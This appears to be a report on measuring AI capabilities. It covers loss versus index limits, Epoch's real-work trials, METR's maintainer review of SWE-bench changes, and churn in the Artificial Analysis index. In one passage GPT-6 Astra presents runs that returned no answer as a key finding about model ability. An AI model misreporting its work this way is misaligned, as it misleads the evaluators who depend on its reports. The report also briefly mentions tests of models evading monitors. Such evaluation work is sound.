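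Loss is attractive because nobody has to choose a set of tests or hire graders. But it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward models for solving problems and completing tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

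| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have practically the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

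The comparison uses Anthropic's index to measure capability, so a sceptic about indexes could object. But the table relies only on the order of the models, and almost nobody would rank GPT-4o above o3. Each developer measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared across companies. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to measure on.

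Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures, including a capability index taken after all training, such as the ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers, which matters because the public index does not show unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three such models, from August, September and November, and that the last scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

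The objection about intervals doesn't apply to an index limit, because a rule such as "no model above 180 until the monitoring works" depends only on which side of a line a model is on. But such a limit has practical weaknesses. Epoch refits its whole statistical model whenever new results arrive, so an AI model's value can shift slightly even if its own data haven't changed. A developer close to the line would have an incentive to argue over which tests belong in the set, or to test its model with a modest budget. And if the tests flatten out before 180, as ARC-AGI and WeirdML do, the estimate near the line will be too imprecise to enforce.

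Anyone who sets such a limit should therefore record the tests, harness, budget and fitted curves on the day it takes effect, and score later models against those curves. The set should include at least four tests on which a model at the limit would score between 10% and 90%. For a limit of 180, a test with WeirdML's slope would need a difficulty between about 153 and 207, and one with ARC-AGI's slope a difficulty between about 170 and 190. A model whose score is within its margin of error of the limit should count as over it, because otherwise a developer could stay below the limit by running fewer tests and reporting a wider interval.

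## Checking the portfolio against real work

A portfolio is worth running only if its scores predict how well a model does the work someone wants from it. Few evaluators check this, because it takes real jobs and people to grade them. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review the work benchmarks GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole job. Epoch AI, which published the review, has tried testing models on its own staff's work.

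### One researcher's job in February 2026

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the first attempt. By then GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval, yet AI's effect on the economy was still small. Anson Ho, a senior researcher, picked three tasks from Epoch's work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI agents to do it. Ho judged none of the results good enough to use.

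The first task was to rebuild the web page for Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than 40 adjustable parameters. Claude Code soon produced a page that worked and looked good, but many of its forecasts were far from the real model's. The second task was to write an article about a forecasting survey. Claude Opus 4.5 left out graphs and some of the survey questions, and it explained one result with claims it had no evidence for. Ho sent about forty comments in two rounds. Claude fixed some faults but introduced others, and Ho would rather have rewritten the article from scratch.

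The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes Ho about two hours of tedious clicking. Claude ended up reading the text one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack and then invented the footnotes.

Ho gave AI a 10% or lower chance of succeeding at each task by the end of 2026, and even odds by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the web page, but expected AI to master the web page first. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to which parts of a job AI will take over first. However, Ho chose the tasks, set the standard and graded the results without a written rubric, so nobody else could repeat the trial.

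### Eleven tasks and six models

In October 2026 Epoch published a larger version with written criteria, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the design in *The Epoch Brief*. Six leading models attempted 11 tasks drawn from the staff's work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

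Graders then checked each product by hand against the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor, while Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The table shows these averages alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

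| Round | Model | ECI | Average on Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Seventeen points is a large gap, but the sample is small. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 20/√11, or about 6 points. The lead would then be unlikely to be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points and the lead would be borderline.

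Other benchmarks gave the opposite result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's launch figures, in which Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the partial-credit score of Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. The two scores covered slightly different sets of tasks, because the leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's 122 tasks after a fallback model took over on those nine. OpenAI also reported that Astra's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA's legal tasks was more than twice Fable's. A buyer with only these figures would have picked Astra for office work.

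The difference is probably in how much of the job the task description specifies. The tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* specify the product in detail so that programs can grade it, while Epoch's leave more for the model to work out. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, describes a similar split among users. Several people with hard mathematical problems praised GPT-6.2 Astra, but Mowshowitz thinks it is poor at working out what the user wanted. Every, a company whose 30-person team tries new models on its own work, reported that nobody there who tried Astra switched back to it. The team found it worse at writing than before and said it stopped too soon when asked to build a whole program.

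### Why 65% is still a rejected piece of work

Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these products if an employee had submitted it. One reason is that models may earn their points on the easier criteria. In research design, for example, the models proposed promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

A single missed criterion can also undermine work that meets the others. In a pilot experiment testing other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. This conclusion was wrong, however clear the write-up, and an evaluator who trusted it would have published scores that understated the models' abilities.

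Fable 5.1 failed more visibly at graphic design. Although Epoch gave it many examples of the house style, its chart was so crowded that readers struggled to see its point. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same brief. In November, however, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings.

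Two work products that each meet 65% of the grading criteria can save different amounts of time, depending on which criteria they miss. Suppose a job takes an employee eight hours and reviewing the model's version takes two. If the missed criteria account for 35% of the work, repairs take 2.8 hours and the employee saves 3.2 hours. If they are the hard ones and account for 80% of the work, repairs take 6.4 hours and the whole job takes 8.4 hours, longer than doing it by hand.

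Reviewing takes much less work once a model almost always meets the standard, because the employee no longer has to look for faults. Epoch has reached that point with one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

Removing the chart task makes the models look slightly worse than they are. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been about 68%. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also covers only tasks that models could not yet do. Epoch should therefore report how many tasks it has handed over to models alongside the average score on the remaining tasks.

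### Code that passes its tests

Epoch's comparison covers one employer's jobs. A larger study looked at a single kind of work, fixing reported problems in open-source software, and measured how far a benchmark's verdict was from that of the people who run the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concerns SWE-bench Verified, whose automatic tests decide whether a change solves the problem. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

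METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. All but 31 of these changes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

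The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, although all of them were already part of the project. Maintainers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If a model passes the tests on 70% of problems and the maintainers would merge its changes on 31%, its corrected merge rate is 31/68, or 46%, and the gap between the two rates shrinks from 39 points to 24.

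The average gap across the five models was 35 points before the correction and 24 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the corrected figure. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem.

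Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 effectively tied on the tests, passing 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 problems, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. In Epoch's November round, people who judged the work like colleagues also found a difference that the benchmark had missed.

METR also found the gap growing by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the growth fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of growth. People using a portfolio can therefore treat the 24-point gap as a warning about the level of a score, but they can't use it to correct a trend.

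Some of METR's choices favoured the models. Maintainers ignored missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, and METR removed leftover debugging files. But each model had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

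METR also assumed that a maintainer would reject every change that failed the automatic tests. When it checked 31 such changes, covering 27 problems, it found one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI found many more faulty tests in the same benchmark, but it audited only tasks that its model kept failing. If the tests reject more good work than METR's small check suggests, the true gap is smaller. Contamination may have the opposite effect, because a model that remembers the official fix could probably satisfy a maintainer more easily than it could when fixing new code.

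### Whether AI help saves time

A maintainer's verdict still doesn't show whether people finish sooner with AI. Measuring that requires comparing the same kind of work done with and without AI. Employees tend to use AI on the jobs it suits, so comparing AI-assisted jobs with the others would overstate the time it saves. A controlled trial avoids this by randomly choosing which jobs may use AI.

METR ran such a trial with the tools of early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a slowdown was not apparent from the benchmark scores. METR thinks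 the gap between test results and maintainers' verdicts makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

Models have improved too much since then for the 19% figure to apply to current tools. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, though, because many companies judge AI tools by asking employees whether they help.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports both employees' opinions and measured success. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers clearly value the agents highly, but their answers are open to the same error as the developers' estimates.

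Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. This was not a controlled trial, so some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

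Naam compares OpenAI's records with extrapolations from METR's time horizons and finds that the real tasks agents could do reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, a forecaster who checked the portfolio against real work in the spring would need a different correction by autumn.

### Few tasks, one employer and graders with a stake

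Eleven tasks are too few to represent an occupation, let alone every office job. A model that failed its only attempt at each of the 11 could still have a true success rate as high as 24% on similar work. But the check only has to catch large errors in the portfolio's predictions, such as when models tie on the index but differ by 17 points on real work.

Epoch is also an unusual employer because it writes about AI, and its standards for a chart or an experiment may be stricter than those of a firm that wants a quick internal summary. The 65% is therefore an unreliable guide to other workplaces, though they can use the same method. Judging work by a single employer's standard is a drawback for an economist, but it is the method's main advantage for a buyer, who is also one employer.

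Grading is harder to defend, because an employee who knows that a model made a chart may judge it more harshly and may have some interest in finding that the model can't do the job. Epoch's staff removed the chart task when a model could do it, which counts a little against the suspicion of bias. Better evidence comes from METR, whose maintainers didn't know the source of the changes and still turned down about half of them. However, METR's reviewers may have recognised some human changes that their projects had merged years earlier, which would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the models look worse by comparison.

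A more serious objection is that Epoch's tasks follow a way of working built for people, in which an employee gets a brief, works alone for a day and hands in a finished product. A company could instead split the job into steps, give the model a template for each and have a person approve the plan before the work starts. Many of the failures might then disappear. The automated chart is a small example of this approach, because Epoch handed over one step and kept the rest. Some users whom Mowshowitz quotes have GPT-6.2 Astra do narrow pieces of work under the direction of another model, which keeps it on task.

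But feedback alone doesn't always fix a weak product, as Ho found after forty comments. Reorganising the work also takes time, and until then a company will get the results of its old method. It makes sense to test that method first. If a template or an earlier check seems likely to prevent the failures, the company can change the method and run the same tasks again.

### Ten tasks of one's own

A team can copy the useful parts of these studies in a few weeks.

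1. Choose about ten jobs that employees finished in the past few months, roughly in proportion to the time each kind of work takes. Nobody should choose a job because AI is known to fail at it, or to do it well. Save the files as they were when the work began, and leave out anything published online.
2. Write the standard before running any model. The people who normally approve the work should list what a product must have before they would accept it, and separately what would merely be nice. Try the list on the employee's own finished version. If that fails, the list is too strict or incomplete.
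3. Give each model what a new employee would get, in the harness the company will use, with the budget it is willing to pay for. Allow one attempt with no help, and record the cost.
4. Mix the models' products with the employees' versions, remove names and other signs of their origin, and have people grade them. Two people should grade some of the same products. For each one, record whether they would accept it, which criteria it missed, and how many minutes they needed to review and repair it. Afterwards, ask them to guess who made it. If they are nearly always right, the grading was not really blind.
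5. Run the same tasks again whenever a new model is a serious candidate, and include some of the old products in the pile so that a change in the graders' strictness shows up.
6. Before anyone sees the grades, write down which model the portfolio predicts will do best and by how much. Compare the two afterwards.

People, not language models, should do the grading, at least at first. In Epoch's November round, models rated their own output above better work by people.

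Three models each doing ten tasks, plus the ten employees' versions, make 40 products to grade. Experts took 109 minutes on average to review a GDPval product. At that rate, grading all 40 once would take about 73 hours, and each new model would add about 18 hours.

With so few tasks, a team has to be careful when its own results contradict the portfolio. Suppose the portfolio favours Model A, but Model B does better on seven of the ten tasks. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the team has learned little. If B does better on nine of the ten, the chance of a split at least that uneven between equally good models is only about 2%, and the team should choose B for this work whatever the index shows.

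Measuring time saved takes more jobs. A team can toss a coin for each new job to decide whether the employee may use AI, estimate beforehand how long the job should take, and record how long it took. If actual times typically differ from the estimates by a factor of about 1.6 either way, detecting a 20% difference between jobs done with and without AI would take about 240 jobs. A department that handles fifty similar jobs a month could finish in five months, though the model might be outdated by then.

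Adjusting the portfolio's weights to reproduce the results on ten tasks would be a mistake, because with nine tests some combination of weights would fit almost any outcome. It is safer to note which single test ranked the models in the same order as the company's own tasks, and to check whether it does so again with the next few releases. A test unrelated to the work would still rank three models correctly one time in six. The chance of it doing so for three separate sets of three models is one in 216, so the team can reasonably rely on a test that does this to decide which new models are worth the 18 hours of grading.

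## Keeping the portfolio current

A test that ranks models correctly now may later give them all nearly the same score. Portfolio maintainers therefore have to keep replacing tests, and each replacement makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. The Artificial Analysis index is a good example because the company publishes a dated list of the index's versions.

### Fourteen months of replacements

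Version 3.0 of the index took effect on 2 September 2025 with ten tests, all with public questions. When version 5.0 came out on 27 October 2026, none of the ten was still in the index in its original form. The table is based on the version history that Artificial Analysis keeps with its methodology.

| Test in version 3.0 | Left the index | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro; AIME 2025, a mathematics competition; LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems | January 2026 | The top models had mastered them |
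| IFBench, a test of following exact instructions | June 2026 | Saturated |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | June 2026 | τ³-Banking replaced it, then AutomationBench in September |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaced it, then 4.0 in September |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2026 | Saturated |
| AA-LCR, questions about long sets of documents | October 2026 | Removed eight weeks after a revision |
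| SciCode | October 2026 | Removed, and now marked "under review" |
| Humanity's Last Exam | October 2026 | HLE-Diamond replaced it |

Saturation explains only some of these changes. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 53% in June, so scores still had plenty of room to rise. In mid-2026, the blogger datamager forecast when each test in the index would stop separating the top models, and expected SciCode and τ³-Banking to last past 2028. Both were out of the index by the end of October. Artificial Analysis also wanted tasks closer to real work and more private questions, and an unsaturated test can fall short on either.

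Newer tests did not last long either. GDPval-AA entered the index in January and had the largest weight, 20%, in June, but Artificial Analysis cut its weight to 10% in September and removed it in October. The physics test CritPt entered in January with a top score of 11.5%, according to VentureBeat. By October, 30 of its 70 problems were too easy for the leading models, though by then the test had corrected wording and allowed models to run code. Every test in the November index had been added or revised in September or later.

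### What happened to Claude Fable 5's score

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on version 4.0 when the model came out on 9 June 2026. A week later, it launched version 4.1 and gave the same model 60. In September, it listed the model at 50 on version 4.3.

The June change had little effect on comparisons because GPT-5.5 also dropped by about five points, leaving the gap between the two models unchanged. In September the scores fell unevenly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied at 61 on version 4.1.1, but Astra led by four points on version 4.2 and by six on version 4.3. Adding a fixed number of points to the new scores would therefore not recover the old ones.

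The highest score on the index is a poor guide to progress for the same reason.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | 50 | GPT-5.2 |
| 9 June | 4.0 | 64.9 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | 60 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | 63 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Early September | 4.1.1 | 66 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4 September | 4.2 | 57 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
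| September | 4.3 | 53 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| 27 October | 5.0 | 58 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November | 5.0.1 | 65 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Every drop in the third column coincides with a new version. The top score had been 73 on version 3.0, so a chart from December 2025 to November 2026 that didn't mark the versions would make the best models appear to get worse.

A model's Elo rating can change even when the test doesn't, because ratings shift as other models join. On GDPval-AA v2, Fable 5 rated 1,818 in mid-June and 1,760 on 17 July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on a group of newer models. To keep its index scores steady, the company freezes, on the day it adds a model, the AA-Briefcase rating that counts towards that model's index score. The rating on the website can still change, so the two may differ.

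### When a test is finished

It is better to treat a test as saturated once the best models score above 90% of what a flawless agent could get, which requires an audit of the tasks to find that maximum. The common rule of using a score above 90% fails when some tasks are broken. For example, faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified might limit even a perfect agent to 84%, so no model would reach the threshold even if the test were no longer useful.

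Maintainers can also estimate when a test will saturate, which gives them time to find a replacement. The best model finished 9.9% of AutomationBench's tasks in April 2026, and by December the leading models were finishing about 65% of its finance tasks. If the finance tasks are typical of the whole test, the odds of success rose from about 1:9 to about 2:1, doubling about every two months. At that pace, the leading models would reach 90%, or odds of 9:1, in another four to five months. A test with a top score of 20% at the start would reach 90% in about ten months, and one that starts at 50% would take only about six.

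datamager suggests three rules for a whole portfolio. At least three tests should be harder than the best model can handle, meaning that it would score below about 50%. No test should supply more than 40% of the measurement, and maintainers should replace any test they expect to saturate within six months. When datamager applied the rules to the Artificial Analysis index, only two tests were hard enough.

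#### Trimming a test or replacing it

Artificial Analysis trimmed CritPt to its 40 hardest problems, but this hardly improves how well the test separates the leading models. The seven models that the company used to choose the problems got full marks on the 30 discarded ones, so removing those problems makes every gap between the models 1.75 times as large, and the random error grows by the same factor. The change does increase CritPt's influence on the index. At least among those seven models, its 10% weight now has the effect that 17.5% would have had on the full set.

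Replacing a test adds new information, but the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The move from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0 changed the tasks, replaced the Terminus 2 harness with mini-swe-agent, and raised the turn limit. If a model scored lower afterwards, the tasks may have been harder for it or the harness less suitable. Running a few models on the old tasks in the new harness would show how much of the drop came from each.

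A test with adjustable difficulty avoids part of this problem. Epoch AI's SpireClimb has models play the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of runs, while top human players win about 85%. Epoch can therefore move to a harder setting and keep the same game, harness and scoring rule. It also tested models on the game's 2026 sequel to check that the scores did not come only from what models had read about the older game. Few paid tasks have a difficulty setting, but a test maker can get a similar effect by writing an easy and a hard version of each task.

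### How often to change

The index had eight versions between June and November 2026. Four changed which tests it included. The other four mainly changed the grading, by switching judges, adjusting how ratings are calculated or correcting the physics grader.

Artificial Analysis had been more cautious earlier in the year. In September it said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches. Because of the delay, a buyer on 3 September would have seen Astra and Sol tied and might reasonably have kept the older model. GPQA Diamond still had a weight of 6% at the time, although datamager already considered it useless for ranking the best models.

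Updating during a launch also raises suspicion about the timing. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 the day after Astra came out, and Fable 5.1's lead over Astra fell from five points to two. The company had been planning the changes for months as part of version 5, but competitors could not check whether the launch had influenced the timing. A maintainer can remove the suspicion by announcing the date and the new tests in advance, and by publishing scores on both versions for a month or so after the change.

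For most portfolios, two scheduled updates a year should be enough if new tests enter with top scores of 20% or less, and so stay useful for about ten months. Maintainers can correct a grader at any time if they regrade every model, as Artificial Analysis did with CritPt in November. Regrading takes little work for an evaluator who has kept the models' original answers. A safety team shouldn't wait for a scheduled update when its hardest test of a dangerous skill saturates, as ExploitBench did.

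### How much of the portfolio should be private

In version 3.0 every question was public. Since then, Artificial Analysis has moved most of the weight to tests with private tasks or answers.

| Version | Private share | Tests with private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (September 2025) | 0% | None |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 18% | AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.2 (September 2026) | 40% | The same two with more weight, and AA-Briefcase |
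| 4.3 (September 2026) | 45% | AutomationBench added |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | 60% | FrontierCode 2.0 added |

The share of the index that comes from public tests limits how much a developer can gain by training on public questions. If such training raised a model's score on every public test by 10 points, its index score would rise by 8.2 points on version 4.1 but only 4 on version 5.0.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12 with version 5. IT之家 takes this as a sign that developers had tuned open-weight models to public questions and that the models lost that advantage. The scores don't fit that explanation well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, trailed by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and 29 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which both have public questions, but by 20 on FrontierCode 2.0, which is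 private. However, Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, and developers had had little time to train for it. A new public test may therefore offer some of a private test's protection for a few months.

Outsiders cannot check private tests for faulty tasks, so readers depend on the owner's honesty. Cognition, which owns FrontierCode and supplies 15% of the index, also sells a programming agent. An owner can reduce the problem by publishing sample tasks and leaving published questions out of the score. Artificial Analysis publishes sample tasks for AA-Briefcase, and it removed the questions in AA-Omniscience's public set from the new edition of that test.

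Keeping about half the tests private seems reasonable for an index that developers quote in their advertising. A company that tests models only for its own use runs less risk of developers training for its tests, since they don't know about them. It can draw those tests from its own jobs, which are already private, and use public tests for the rest.

### Comparing scores across versions

The simplest way to connect two versions is to run the same models on both. Four leading models have scores on versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, and their scores on 4.3 are 11.75 points lower on average. Adding 11.75 to Fable 5's score of 50 gives about 62, close to its score of 60 on version 4.1. But the same conversion gives Astra about 65 instead of its actual 61, and Sol 59 instead of 61. This conversion is accurate enough for a chart that covers several years, but not for ranking models a few points apart.

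Rescoring every old model would be more accurate, but few evaluators can afford it. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index takes 6,252 attempts, including repeats, to test one model at one effort setting. Raschka found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of the models in his online gallery of language-model designs, but only 15 had a version 5.0 score on 2 November. Running the other 72 would take about 450,000 attempts. Globaia switched its chart of AI progress to the Epoch Capabilities Index because only the newest models had version 5 scores.

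A cheaper plan is to rescore about eight old models that range from weak to strong. Some should have open weights, so that the maintainer can still run them after developers withdraw other models. The maintainer should also keep running some retired tests on new models without counting the results in the overall score. Artificial Analysis does this with GPQA Diamond, IFBench and τ³-Banking.

#### The Progress Index

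With version 5, Artificial Analysis added the Progress Index, which puts the major models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. Like Epoch AI's index, it uses item response theory to account for each test's difficulty, so adding a hard test doesn't make every model look weaker. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index for charts over time, including the falling price of a given level of ability, and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing the current leaders. With two indexes, the company can change the tests in one without disrupting the other.

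Whoever maintains such a scale has to decide whether old scores may change. Epoch AI's regular refits correct early mistakes but can move a published score by a few points. datamager built a scale from four periods of the Artificial Analysis index and froze each model's score once it was published, which also makes any early error permanent. The scale fixes OpenAI's o1 at 1,200 and puts GPT-5 at 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,900. When datamager measured old models again with a newer set of tests, their scores stayed within 1%, while the same change of version had moved the published index by about 30% on average. This is encouraging, but datamager did not publish the code with the results.

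Changing the tests behind a capability scale can alter the distances between models even when their ranking stays almost the same. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of AI falls after adjusting for model quality. Leaving out the benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings. But it changed the estimated annual fall in price, 0.73 log points, by 0.49. A maintainer who removes a test should therefore calculate the trend with and without it, and publish both results if they differ.

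### Reviews by outsiders

Maintainers don't have to check every candidate test themselves, because Epoch AI reviews other people's benchmarks and labels them verified, flawed or lacking enough information for a verdict. According to Mantell and Stewart, the October 2026 batch had one verified benchmark, three flawed ones and four without enough information. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are, but maintainers who relied on the four that couldn't be judged would be taking their quality on trust.

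A test labeled "flawed" can still be useful. Epoch, for example, still runs the sound part of SWE-bench Verified. If information about a test is missing, a maintainer can ask the test's owner for it and run the test without counting it in the meantime. Private tests are likely to be the hardest to review, so a maintainer who wants 60% of the weight to be private should ask the owners to let an independent reviewer see the tasks. Epoch also makes benchmarks, including FrontierMath and SpireClimb, so somebody else should review those.

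*BenchMIRT*, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, estimates which abilities each question in a test measures, so that researchers can build smaller tests with a clearer purpose. A maintainer could use the results to cut questions that don't measure what the test is meant to cover.

### A checklist for admitting and retiring tests

Admit a test if:

- a known correct solution passes every task, and an agent that does nothing scores zero;
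- the best model scores between about 10% and 20%, or up to 50% if a replacement is likely within six months;
- the test has enough tasks to detect the differences that matter, given its weight;
- it ranks at least some current models differently from the tests already in the portfolio, or covers work that they leave out;
- someone outside the organisation that owns it has inspected the tasks;
- the owner corrects reported errors and numbers each edition;
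- about eight older models have taken it, so that the new scores connect with the old ones.

Retire a test if:

- the best models score above 90% of what a flawless agent could get, or will probably do so before the next update;
- models do much better on its public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty;
- an audit finds so many faulty tasks that they could account for the gaps between the leading models;
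- the work it represents no longer matters to the people who use the portfolio.

The maintainer should keep running a retired test, with zero weight, for at least one more version of the portfolio. If the test has leaked or has faulty tasks, the maintainer should also mark its old scores, because a reader who finds them in a chart two years later will have no other way to know about the problem.
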